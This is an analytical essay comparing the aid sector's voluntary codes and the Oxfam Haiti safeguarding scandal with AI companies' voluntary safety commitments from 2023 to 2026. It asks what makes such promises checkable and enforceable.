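# What the humanitarian sector's self-regulation record predicts for voluntary AI company commitments

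## Aid agencies' codes and AI companies' commitments

Aid agencies have largely regulated themselves since the early 1990s. Organisations such as Oxfam, Save the Children and the Red Cross societies bring food, water, shelter and medical care to people caught in wars and disasters, and no international body licenses them or inspects their work. Instead, they developed codes of conduct, technical standards and, later, audits. More than a hundred such international initiatives now exist. Since 2023 the companies that develop the most capable AI systems have begun to regulate themselves in a similar way, promising to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety policies and, most recently, hire outside auditors.

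Self-regulation is when organisations in a sector write, adopt and oversee their own rules. It rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that the law does not require them to make. The aid sector has three decades of experience with such promises, and the AI sector has a little over three years. Some of the aid sector's failures have been very public, and the best known is sexual exploitation by Oxfam staff in Haiti.

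### Why both sectors wrote their own rules

Little binding law covers either sector's work where it takes place. An aid agency may have its headquarters in Britain, its money from Sweden and the United States, and its staff in a country whose government has collapsed. A charity regulator at home reads the accounts and donor governments attach conditions to their grants, but hardly anyone with legal power oversees the work in the refugee camp. AI companies are easier to locate, yet a model trained in California reaches users nearly everywhere. The governments and companies that signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris in November 2026 gave this as a reason for acting together, writing that frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).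 The United States, where most of these companies are based, has not passed a general AI law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described a September 2026 accord between the companies and the US government as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse.

Outsiders also cannot see the work. Aid donors pay for services that other people receive, so the people who know whether a well has water in it do not decide on next year's grant. AI companies sell directly to their users, who can stop buying a product with ordinary faults but cannot tell whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, or how it behaved in tests before release. Trump made much the same point when he defended self-policing to reporters: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

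Political scientists who study non-profits call one way around this problem an accountability club. Its members accept extra rules in exchange for the reputation that membership brings. A donor who cannot inspect an agency can at least check whether it is a member. This works only if membership is harder for careless organisations than for careful ones. If any organisation can join by signing and none ever has to leave, donors learn little from knowing that an agency belongs.

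Fear of government regulation also played a part, though a smaller one than people often suppose. In the 1990s some aid workers argued that governments would write standards if agencies did not. That was mostly unlikely, because European donor governments welcomed better practice but did not want to draft rules themselves. The agencies were influenced more by their loss of public standing after the Rwandan refugee crisis. AI companies face a more concrete threat of regulation, since some US states have already legislated.

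### The codes in order

A code can require three kinds of evidence from organisations that adopt it. A signature adds the organisation's name to a list. A self-report is the organisation's own account or score of how well it complies. In an audit, an outsider examines the evidence and reaches a finding. The main codes in the two sectors compare as follows.

| Date | Code | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
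| 1994 | Red Cross and NGO Code of Conduct | Signature |
| 1997 onwards | Sphere standards for disaster relief | None; agencies use the handbook as they see fit |
| 2007 | Humanitarian Accountability Partnership (HAP) standard | Self-report by members; audit for those seeking a certificate |
| 2014, revised 2024 | Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS) | Self-assessment or audit; outside verification before any claim to comply |
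| July 2023 | White House commitments on AI | Signature, with public reports on models |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments on AI | Signature, plus a published safety framework |
| September 2026 | White House accord on AI | Signature, plus an outside auditor of each company's choosing |
| November 2026 | Paris Call on AI | Signature, with support for outside evaluation "where appropriate" |

### Aid agencies, 1994 to 2024

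The first of these codes began inside the Red Cross. In 1991 the movement's Council of Delegates asked the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) to gather experts and study whether a code was possible. The federation then worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross and a network of large non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to produce the 1994 Code of Conduct, according to the IFRC's *Code of Conduct for the Movement and NGOs in Disaster Relief*. Its ten principles include giving aid on the basis of need alone and being accountable both to the people agencies assist and to those who fund them. Eight organisations, including Oxfam, sponsored the code, according to CARE's *Code of Conduct* (2017).

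An agency that accepts the *Code of Conduct for the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* is added to a public list, and nothing further happens. The Code describes itself as a voluntary code "enforced by the will of the organisation accepting it". In the preface to an early reprint by the Humanitarian Practice Network, the network's coordinator welcomed the Code but found surprisingly little in it about how it should operate in practice.

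Events in central Africa overtook it almost at once. In July 1994, after the genocide in Rwanda, some 850,000 refugees crossed into the Zairean town of Goma in five days. About 170 agencies arrived to help, with $1.4 billion between them. Roughly 50,000 refugees died of disease and violence in the first month. A large international evaluation in 1996 placed most of the blame on governments and diplomats, but it was also hard on the agencies. According to HQAI's *Our story*, the evaluators called the existing mechanisms for holding NGOs to professional standards "inadequate".

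Aid agencies launched Sphere in 1997 to give the Code's principles practical content. Its handbook sets minimum standards and quantities, such as 15 litres of water per person per day. Aid workers adopted it widely, but Sphere has no members, signatories or means of enforcement, so outsiders have no grounds to object if an agency ignores it.

The Humanitarian Accountability Partnership (HAP), which agencies set up in Geneva in 2003, went further than the Code of Conduct. Its members reported on their own progress, and under the standard it published in 2007, thirteen years after the Code, an agency could volunteer for an audit that determined whether it was certified.

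By then the sector had developed too many standards. HAP, Sphere and People In Aid, which focused on how agencies manage their staff, consulted more than 2,000 aid workers and heard that the standards needed harmonising. The result was their *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (CHS, 2014). The CHS, now the sector's main voluntary standard, makes nine commitments to people affected by crisis. They cover whether aid is relevant and timely and avoids doing harm, whether people can take part in decisions and complain safely, and how agencies coordinate, learn, manage staff and handle money. Each commitment includes key actions for staff and responsibilities for the organisation.

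The 2014 text's rule on public claims is more relevant here than most of its commitments. Any organisation may state that it is working towards applying the standard, but it may claim to comply only after "objective verification". The 1994 Code had no such requirement. Under the 2014 rule, each agency is still free not to claim compliance.

HAP and People In Aid merged in 2015 into the CHS Alliance, the membership body that promotes the standard and runs the scheme for verifying compliance with it. Agencies can be verified in three main ways. In a self-assessment, an organisation scores its own compliance. In independent verification, an outside auditor records the organisation's progress without passing or failing it. Certification ends in a pass or fail decision. The Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI), a non-profit whose own scheme an external body accredits, carries out the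 audits. Its auditors read documents and interview staff at head office, then visit a selection of country programmes, where they also talk to people receiving aid. According to HQAI's *CHS Certification*, a certificate lasts three years, maintenance audits are annual and mostly remote, the public can read a summary report, and HQAI can suspend or withdraw the certificate of an organisation that falls short.

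The 2024 revision of the CHS kept the nine commitments, simplified their wording and extended them beyond emergencies to anyone in a vulnerable situation. It did not make certification compulsory.

### AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, to share information about risks and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments named no one to check whether companies kept them. Outside testing differs from a compliance audit because it assesses whether a model is dangerous, not whether the company did what it promised, and a company can pass either one while failing the other.

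In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks. These are policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic had issued the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit. Typically, a company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it and tests its models during development. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have particular safeguards in place before it continues. The companies at Seoul also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The same company writes the framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and may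 revise the text, so the closest equivalent in the aid sector is self-assessment against an organisation's own written rules.

The companies' voluntary commitments came to include audits in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), its main terms are internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted that no one had announced any means of enforcing it.

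It also set no deadlines before December. By 31 December, each of the six companies is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a first board committee review by the same day. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

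The Élysée presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, after the accord but before its deadlines (*Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where appropriate, and to maintain ways of shutting a model down. Governments and companies jointly promised to work on common evaluation methods and on sharing information about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

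Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, with a note that the statement remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, lists nine countries, with Britain and Japan among the additions, and nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. On either list, only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Anyone checking what an AI company has promised therefore has to look it up under each text separately, much as donors did with aid agencies before 2014.

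State laws now overlap with some of these commitments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to the trade outlet The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). These laws legally require the largest developers to do some things that companies had previously only promised, most clearly publishing safety frameworks. The signatories of the September accord allowed for more such laws, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

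### From the aid record to a forecast

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how frequently something happened in comparable cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 agencies signed a code and 20 of them later submitted to an audit. A forecaster who knew nothing else would start with a 20% chance that an AI company that signed a commitment will submit to an audit, then adjust for the company's circumstances. The company has a deadline, which should raise the estimate, but it may also be protecting trade secrets worth billions, which should lower it. The final estimate can differ from 20%, but a forecaster who ends at 90% has to explain which circumstances justify the difference.

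The aid record shows how many organisations signed codes, how many let auditors in, how many complaints arrived and how they were handled, but it covers only one sector. Aid agencies share donors, press coverage and scandals, so similar behaviour by a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent trials. Another sector, such as chemicals or nuclear power, might produce different figures. Even if voluntary codes disappointed among aid agencies, they would not necessarily disappoint among AI companies. The inference also depends on how alike the two sectors are, and they differ in money, number of organisations and the kind of harm at stake.

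The record is also useful as a list of ways a promise can fail. Someone drafting an AI commitment can go through the list and ask what in the draft would prevent each failure. A single well-documented case is useful for this even if nobody knows how typical it was.

Those places lie along a sequence of six steps, each of which can undo the ones before it:

1. Someone has to write the promise in terms specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, and persuade the organisations that matter to sign.
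2. Someone other than the signatory has to check.
3. Staff who see a breach need to be able to report it and keep their jobs.
4. The people on whom the work has effects, whether aid recipients or users of AI and the wider public, need a complaint channel, meaning a route by which they can report harm and get an answer.
5. Organisations have to share what they learn about incidents, so that a danger one of them has discovered does not catch the next one unprepared.
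6. A breach has to cost the organisation something, including when competitors are gaining on it or its funders would rather not know.

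## The Haiti case and the scandals around it

By July 2011, when managers in Oxford learned that staff in Haiti were paying local women for sex, Oxfam GB had measures in place for most of these steps. Oxfam GB, the British member of the Oxfam confederation, had sponsored the 1994 Code, had its own policy on sexual exploitation, ran a telephone complaints line in Haiti and answered to a regulator, the Charity Commission for England and Wales. The Commission later reviewed more than 7,000 items of evidence on the case, and the record of who knew what and when is fuller than for most failures of self-regulation.

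### Haiti, 2010 and 2011

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 killed more than 220,000 people and left over 1.5 million homeless. Oxfam responded with a team of about 100 and had 550 people in Haiti by August, according to the *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee* that Oxfam GB gave British MPs in 2018.

Warnings came within months. In June 2010 the country director, Oxfam's most senior manager in Haiti, learned that a male international employee was sexually harassing female colleagues. He gave the man a final written warning and told Oxfam's head office in Oxford. He also knew of allegations that three international staff were paying for sex, but managers in Haiti do not seem to have passed those on. These details come from the Commission's full inquiry report, as quoted in *An alternative perspective to the regulator's inquiry report on Oxfam* (Hind, 2019). Hind,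 who ran the Commission until 2010, wrote in defence of Oxfam's former leaders.

Two teams from Oxford visited that year and missed the problem. Internal auditors came in August, and their main recommendations were about strategy, management and funding. In November an accountability team arrived with an investigator trained in sexual exploitation cases. The team recorded ten such cases, all involving local volunteers and none involving international staff.

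On 12 July 2011 a senior employee told Oxfam's loss prevention team that some international staff were regularly using prostitutes in Oxfam accommodation. The employee also alleged sexual harassment, fraud, negligence and nepotism. Before the investigators left for Haiti, a second senior colleague accused the country director himself. The 2010 allegations of the same conduct had gone no further than him. He admitted paying for sex at his Oxfam-funded residence and offered to resign. Oxfam agreed to "a phased and dignified exit" if he cooperated with the rest of the investigation, and he left on 24 August.

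The investigators interviewed 40 witnesses and examined the conduct of ten people, including the director. They found six guilty of gross misconduct. Oxfam dismissed four of the six, and the other two resigned before the investigation ended. The director also resigned. Of the remaining three, Oxfam cleared one, gave another a final written warning for leaking a confidential investigation report, and extended the third's probation by a month after a hearing about violence against contractors. According to the German broadcaster DW, some of the men under investigation had threatened a witness.

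It is still unclear how many of them paid for sex. DW counted seven from Oxfam's internal report. Hind, working from the regulator's report, counted three substantiated cases, in which an investigation found enough evidence to support the allegation.

### What Oxfam told donors and the regulator

Oxfam disclosed the affair at the time but gave different accounts to different audiences. On 25 August 2011 its lawyers told the Charity Commission that nine staff had faced disciplinary procedures and that some had lost their jobs for gross misconduct, which included "inappropriate sexual behaviour", bullying and intimidation of employees. They also said there had been no allegations or evidence of abuse of beneficiaries, the sector's word for people who receive aid. Four days later the Commission replied that it had "no regulatory concerns".

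The Department for International Development (DFID), then the British government's aid ministry and a major donor to Oxfam, was told less. The passage Oxfam later quoted from its letter of 5 September lists bringing Oxfam's name into disrepute, abuse of power and bullying, but does not mention sex. A press release that day used similar terms, and Oxfam said in 2018 that lawyers had advised it against giving specifics. Hind quotes a letter to the Haitian government with nearly the same wording.

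All of these accounts omitted the fact that staff had paid for sex and the possibility that some of the victims were children. Oxfam's investigators had not substantiated the claims about under-age girls, but they wrote in their final report that "it cannot be ruled out". When the story broke, the Charity Commission (2018) stated that Oxfam's 2011 report had not mentioned potential sexual crimes involving minors, and that the Commission would have handled the matter differently had it known the details.

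The assurance about beneficiaries depended on what "beneficiaries" meant. Oxfam used the word for people who directly received its help. The Commission thought it should cover everyone in Haiti affected by the earthquake, which would clearly have included the women. An official in London reading Oxfam's letter could not have known which meaning Oxfam intended.

### The inquiry and its critics

The Times published the story on 9 February 2018. That day, Oxfam denied a cover-up and said it had investigated as soon as it heard the allegations, DW reported. On 12 February the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, its most serious form of investigation. A week later Oxfam International, which coordinates the confederation, published the 2011 internal report with names removed.

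Until then Oxfam had a good reputation for safeguarding, which means preventing staff from harming the people they serve or each other, and responding when they do. In December 2017 the Charity Commission had credited the charity with "a strong policy framework" and several examples of best practice. Researchers at Tufts University had also cited Oxfam as an example of best practice that year. One of them, Dyan Mazurana, later told reviewers that her team had asked people across the sector who was doing a good job. The team had no opportunity to look at individual cases.

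The reviewers who spoke to Mazurana did look at cases. Oxfam had hired them, under the inquiry's supervision, to examine its safeguarding since 2011, excluding Haiti. INEQE Group's *Oxfam GB Independent Safeguarding Review* (2018) covers 245 incidents. The reviewers judged that 146 of them needed a serious incident report to the regulator, and that 107 of those 146 might involve a crime. Oxfam had kept its register of cases poorly. The copy it sent the Commission in 2015 covered 122 incidents from the previous four years, and ten entries had no date. The review's chair, whom the Commission had appointed, objected that the findings on safeguarding arrangements before 2017 went beyond the terms of reference. The lead reviewer disagreed and kept them in.

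The Commission published its own findings on 11 June 2019. It concluded that Oxfam:

- missed chances to identify and tackle early warnings before the events of 2011;
- did not adequately follow up whether victims of sexual misconduct in Haiti were minors, and did not report allegations of child abuse by its staff there;
- dealt with the accused inconsistently, "notably by appearing to treat senior staff more leniently than junior staff";
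- gave donors and the Commission reports that were "not as full and frank" as they should have been about the nature and seriousness of the problems;
- put too few resources into safeguarding between 2015 and 2017, and as late as 2017 had not delivered promised increases.

Oxfam's own timeline supports the last of these. Its safeguarding team had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff in December 2015 and three and a half a month later, for a charity working in more than 50 countries. Safeguarding staff, including Helen Evans, the team's former head, had warned that this was not enough. Oxfam did not decide to expand the team to six posts until December 2017, and it was still advertising the new posts when the scandal broke.

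The Commission judged that some of these failings amounted to mismanagement. It gave Oxfam an official warning on 7 June 2019 and three days later directed the trustees to submit an action plan. Devex, an aid-sector news site, reported about 20 official warnings and notices of warnings between 2017 and 2019. On the most damaging charge, Hind quotes the full report as stating that the inquiry "found no record of a 'cover up'". But the Commission had the impression that a wish to protect Oxfam's reputation and its relationships with donors had influenced how it handled the matter.

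Oxfam accepted the findings. Its former trustees and executives replied through a law firm, in a statement that Civil Society published in *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019). They wrote that they had been appalled in 2011 and had acted immediately, suspending the suspects, dismissing four people and making the dismissals public. They also conceded that "our efforts in 2011 and subsequently were insufficient".

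Hind conceded much less, arguing that Oxford could not have acted on warnings that never left Haiti, and that completing an investigation within three months, with seven people gone, was the opposite of tolerating bad behaviour. *Rough Justice*, from DSC, a body that trains and advises charities, makes a similar complaint, calling most of the individual mismanagement findings "at best, contestable".

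In 2011 Oxfam's chief executive received an email that appeared to come from girls aged 12 and 13 who had been abused. Managers doubted it because it was in English and came from an anonymous account. The chief executive replied asking for more information, and the email later proved to be fake, according to Hind. He added that reporting the allegations to the Haitian authorities might have endangered the girls, had they existed, because the alleged acts were illegal. The Commission thought Oxfam should have tried harder to trace the sender and should have told local police. The fact that the email was fake does not settle the dispute, because nobody at Oxfam could be sure of that when they had to decide what to do.

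The other dispute concerns the country director. Oxfam's code of conduct banned commercial sex with beneficiaries, sex with anyone under 18, and sexual conduct that brought Oxfam into disrepute. A related policy extended the ban on paying for sex to countries where prostitution was illegal, and let local managers ban it elsewhere. Managers in Oxford looked up Haitian law and concluded that selling sex was illegal but buying it was not. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had imposed a local ban, and the director himself headed local management. Senior staff decided that he had not breached the code and that accepting his resignation was the only sure way to remove him. The Commission found it "difficult to accept" that they had not treated what he admitted as a potential breach.

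Hind's account may well be fair to the managers. But if they read the code correctly, it had a serious gap, because it allowed a director to pay for sex in Oxfam's house, in a country full of destitute earthquake survivors. The common code that Oxfam's affiliates adopted in October 2017 closes that gap by forbidding staff to exchange money or goods for sex with anyone.

After the inquiry, the Charity Commission stopped relying on Oxfam's own account of its progress. Oxfam had told the Commission that 67 of the 79 INEQE recommendations were complete by June 2019, according to GCPS Consulting (2020), the firm that then checked. Oxfam drew up the shortlist of assessors, but the Commission interviewed the candidates and approved both the choice and the method. Under the September 2026 accord, by contrast, each AI company chooses its own auditor. Oxfam's assessors read nearly 3,500 documents and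 held interviews remotely because of the pandemic. *Charity inquiry follow-up* (Charity Commission, 2021) gives their scores for 100 promised actions. Oxfam had fully completed 69, had made serious efforts on 25 that still needed work, and had partly completed four. The remaining two were not assessed because they required changes to a code of conduct that belonged to Oxfam International.

The assessors also found three incidents from between June 2019 and March 2020 that Oxfam should have reported to the regulator but had not. The charity blamed human error during a change of procedures, and the Commission accepted this. By then Oxfam had tripled its safeguarding budget and appointed a director of safeguarding, and in February 2021 the Commission ended its special supervision. The scores are good evidence that Oxfam did what it had promised, but weaker evidence that abuse became rarer, which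 the assessors did not set out to measure.

### The safeguards Oxfam already had

Oxfam was already involved in self-regulation in 2011. It had signed the INGO Accountability Charter, under which international charities report on their own conduct, and had seats on the boards of Sphere, People In Aid and ALNAP, a network for learning and accountability in aid. *Oxfam GB Accountability Report 2011* (Saunders and Jestico, 2011) also mentions joint work with HAP but does not describe Oxfam as certified. The report covers the year to March 2011. It presents Haiti as a success and describes accountability activities "embedded into the responses from the outset".

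Oxfam's internal safeguards were more substantial than its memberships. Each one failed for its own reason.

| Safeguard | In place before July 2011? | Used? | Why it did not stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside codes and the INGO Charter | Yes | Yes, through Oxfam's own reports | They put no outside auditor in Haiti |
| Staff code and sexual exploitation policy | Yes, policy since 2008 | Yes, in the 2011 hearings | They did not clearly ban paying adults for sex |
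| Reporting to the country director | Yes | Yes, in 2010 | He kept the allegations about paid sex in Haiti, and admitted the same conduct in 2011 |
| Internal audit | Yes | Yes, August 2010 | Its main recommendations concerned strategy, management and funding |
| Accountability review | Yes | Yes, November 2010 | It focused on systems for aid recipients and recorded no cases against international staff |
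| Free telephone complaints line | Yes | Yes, widely | The allegations that led to action came from senior staff |
| Dedicated safeguarding coordinator | From March 2011 | Too new to judge | One part-time post served the whole organisation |
| Confidential whistleblowing line | No, set up in September 2011 | No | It did not exist |
| Serious incident report to the regulator | Yes | Yes, August 2011 | It came after the harm and left out the most serious facts |

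Oxfam knew about some of these weaknesses. Saunders and Jestico wrote that Oxfam was better at giving people information than at seeking their complaints, and that most complaints from its overseas programmes never reached headquarters. Oxfam had done comparatively well in a UN survey of its capacity to prevent sexual exploitation, but completing the survey convinced it that it needed to do more, so it created the coordinator's post. Self-assessment had some value here because it exposed a gap and led to a hire, although the hire came over a year after the earthquake.

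The safeguard that worked was a senior employee who went over the country director's head. Within two weeks, investigators were in Haiti. The state regulator did worse, although it had legal powers that no voluntary scheme has. In 2011 it accepted Oxfam's summary within four days. Legislation may therefore not cure the faults of self-regulation, because a regulator that relies on the organisation's own account is in much the same position as a donor.

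### Whether Haiti was an exception

Oxfam's safeguarding failures extended beyond Haiti. In the INEQE sample, 16 of the 21 potential crimes with child victims arose in the trading arm, which runs the charity's shops. Oxfam International also appointed a separate commission of nine outsiders to examine the whole confederation. Edwards (2019), in *Oxfam*, reported that the commission found "ineffective reporting mechanisms" and safeguarding failures across the confederation. The commissioners thought sexual abuse was a problem throughout the aid sector. Inquiries at other organisations support them at least in showing that similar failures occurred before and after those at Oxfam.

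The earliest major case came to light nine years before Oxfam's investigation. In October and November 2001, consultants for the UN refugee agency and Save the Children UK visited refugee communities in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone to study sexual violence and exploitation of children. They spoke to about 1,500 children and adults, individually and in groups. The two organisations released the consultants' report in early 2002. It contained allegations against 67 people from more than 40 agencies. Refugees said aid workers, most of them locally hired men, traded food, medicine, plastic sheeting and school places for sex with girls under 18.

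The consultants collected allegations and did not try to prove them. The UN's internal oversight office then sent investigators, who could not confirm the specific stories in the report. They looked into 43 possible cases of their own and substantiated ten. Neither the report nor the investigation shows the true extent of the abuse, because group interviews pick up rumour and can count the same man twice, while an investigator needs a victim who is willing to be identified and evidence that has survived for months in a refugee camp. Both established that aid workers had exploited refugees, and in 2003 the UN Secretary-General barred UN staff from exchanging money, jobs or goods for sex. Oxfam's code in 2011 was therefore looser than a rule the UN had written eight years earlier.

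Save the Children UK, which had helped expose the abuse in West Africa, later mishandled complaints at its own head office. Three women on its staff complained about the chief executive's messages and comments, the last of them in 2015, and another senior executive also faced a complaint. The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry in 2018 into how the charity had dealt with the complaints, and published its findings in March 2020. It did not rule on the alleged conduct, but it found mismanagement, in part because the charity had handled the 2015 complaints against its chief executive informally instead of under its disciplinary procedure. The complainants were office workers in London with employment contracts and access to lawyers, so many of the explanations that fit Haiti, such as the chaos after the earthquake or the poverty of the women there, do not apply. In both cases, the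 organisation departed from its normal procedure when the accused was a senior leader.

The largest of these scandals involved the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, during the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In September 2020 two news organisations, The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, published the accounts of 51 women who accused aid workers of sexually exploiting them, often by offering jobs in exchange for sex. WHO appointed an independent commission, which interviewed dozens of alleged victims as well as staff. In September 2021 the commission reported that it had identified 83 alleged perpetrators, 21 of whom worked for WHO, and heard nine allegations of rape. It found structural failures and individual negligence, and criticised WHO staff for tending to disregard complaints not made in writing.

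Oxfam's difficulty over the word "beneficiary" came up again in Congo. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported on a confidential UN investigation into how WHO managers had handled one of the complaints. The investigators concluded that the managers had not violated the agency's policy on sexual exploitation, because the woman had received no aid from WHO and so was not a beneficiary. Ten years after Haiti, WHO's policy protected only people who received its aid, though its staff had power over everyone living nearby. The drafter of an AI commitment must make the same choice about whether it covers only a company's users or also the people those users harm.

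Unlike Oxfam and Save the Children, WHO is an intergovernmental agency, and its conduct rules bind its staff as a condition of employment. If similar failures occur under binding rules, the voluntary nature of the aid sector's codes cannot be the whole explanation. Both Haiti and Congo had rapid hiring, large differences in power between staff and local people, and complaints that had to pass through managers.

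Inquiries like these are good at reconstructing how a failure happened. Investigators can compel or request documents, date them and ask each manager what he or she knew. The resulting chain of events often holds up even when people dispute the blame, as they do over Oxfam. The inquiries are weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because the West Africa consultants went looking for sexual violence and the other inquiries followed public allegations. When an agency's safeguards work, nobody has a reason to open an inquiry, so the success goes unrecorded. Four scandals among thousands of aid organisations over two decades would be equally consistent with abuse being rare and with it being widespread but mostly hidden.

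Counting reported incidents does not solve this problem. Oxfam began publishing figures on sexual abuse allegations in 2007, which made it look worse than agencies that published nothing. The INEQE reviewers declined to rank Oxfam against other charities because they could find no detailed evidence of safeguarding quality anywhere in the sector. Mazurana told them that when her team approached the other large agencies named as good examples, the agencies replied, "do not put us as best practice, what we are doing is abysmal".

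## Writing a commitment and getting organisations to sign it

The dispute over Oxfam's country director in Haiti was partly about the wording of the charity's staff code. Managers in Oxford and officials at the Charity Commission agreed on what he had done but disagreed about whether he might have broken the code. Auditors, whistleblowers and complainants can show a breach only if the wording of a commitment makes clear what would count as one.

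### What makes a promise checkable

A checkable promise specifies who has to do what, a threshold that two strangers would measure in the same way, a date, and someone who will look. The seventh principle of the 1994 Code of Conduct has none of these. It reads: "Ways shall be found to involve programme beneficiaries in the management of relief aid." Nobody in particular has to find the ways, and an agency could satisfy the principle by asking one village elder where to put a tap. A version that an agency could visibly break might run as follows, with invented numbers:

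> Within 60 days of starting work in a camp or district, the country director will set up a committee of aid recipients, at least half of them women. A manager with the power to change the programme will meet the committee every month. The agency will publish the minutes in the local language within 14 days, and an outside auditor will interview five committee members each year.

If an agency promises to set up a committee within 60 days and has none on day 61, its staff, the people in the camp and the auditor can all say that it has broken the promise.

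The White House commitments of 2023 were more specific than the Code but still set no threshold. One of them concerns red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Companies promised "a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major releases of new models "within scope". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask how much red-teaming that means.

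The words "within scope" concealed a larger gap. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company that stayed one step behind its leading rival could have released model after model without owing anyone a test. For the companies that joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. A checkable version would avoid the comparison altogether:

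> At least 30 days before releasing any new general-purpose model, the company's head of safety will give two outside testing organisations access to it. The organisations will test whether the model helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks and whether it can copy itself. On the day of release, the company will publish both organisations' reports, removing only details that would help an attacker. A named public body will keep a list of releases and missing reports.

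A company might understandably prefer the original. The new version delays it by a month, during which a competitor may be shipping, and gives someone else the final decision on its model.

A promise can be precise without being valuable. The six companies in the September 2026 accord have to hire an auditor by 31 December. Anyone will be able to tell whether they did, but not what the auditor will find. The accord's next deadline, 31 January, is for "minimum internal standards", but each company decides what its minimum is.

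### Why organisations join

The more precise a promise is, the more burdensome it is to sign. Gugerty and Prakash, in *Voluntary Regulation of NGOs and Nonprofits*, explain why organisations might sign anyway. They borrow terms from political economy, treating the donor as a principal and the charity as its agent. The agent does the work, knows far more than the donor about how it is going, and may have interests of its own. Joining an accountability club gives a careful charity a way to show donors that it is careful. Prakash and Gugerty (2010), in *Trust but Verify?*, describe members as trying to set themselves apart from organisations that do not join. Members may also hope to attract more funding or to make politicians less inclined to pass new laws.

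The main threat to a club is free riding, where an organisation benefits from the club's reputation without paying to follow its rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that membership brings an agency 100 in extra donations, joining costs 10, and following the rules costs a careful agency 40. The careful agency gains 50, while a careless agency that signs and ignores the rules gains 90 and so has a stronger reason to join.

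Suppose the club now audits its members, at a cost of 20 each. It catches half of the rule-breakers and expels them, and each expelled agency loses 200 in donations. The careful agency still gains 30 by joining, but the careless one would lose 30 on average, so it stays out. If the audit cost 70, the careful agency would stay out too. The reward of 100 for membership isn't fixed either, since donors who notice careless members will stop rewarding membership.

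Gugerty and Prakash therefore place clubs on a scale from weak to strong. Deloffre (2016) summarises their scheme in *Global accountability communities*. A weak club's standards take only marginal effort beyond what the law and donors already require, and its members pledge to follow a code with little verification. A strong club demands a lot from organisations that want to join, monitors its members and punishes those that break the rules. Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash (2016) point out in *Regulation by Reputation* that monitoring and sanctions make membership more burdensome, which is the trade-off in the example above.

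Deloffre herself thinks this model misses much of what happened among aid agencies. She traced HAP's origins to a 1997 pilot project on an ombudsman, an independent official who would hear complaints about aid. The thirteen members of the project that followed included Oxfam, World Vision, the UN refugee agency, and the Danish and British government aid departments. Club theory treats donors as the audience for a signal, but these government donors helped write the rules, and Deloffre found that they changed their own ideas about accountability while doing so. She describes the result as a community whose members learned shared norms from working together, without coercion by governments. HAP's seven principles included monitoring compliance and addressing complaints, neither of which had a section in the 1994 Code.

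The two accounts differ on what happens to a club that outsiders ignore. If organisations join to send donors a signal, they should gradually leave once donors stop noticing it, but they should stay if they have come to believe in the rules.

### The 1994 Code after ten years

By 2004 the Code had 304 signatories. Hilhorst reported in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Dead or alive?* that they made little explicit use of it. Agencies taught the Code in induction courses, but staff rarely referred to it when they planned programmes or negotiated access to an area. Hilhorst drew on interviews, a survey of 115 representatives of signatory organisations and a conference of 130 practitioners and policymakers in The Hague.

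Many of them still valued the Code as a short statement of common principles that distinguished aid workers from governments and armies. One interviewee said colleagues did not quote the principles because "the principles are part of them". Deloffre's account predicts answers like this, but so does the hypothesis that signing changed nothing, since an agency that had never acted on the Code could say the same.

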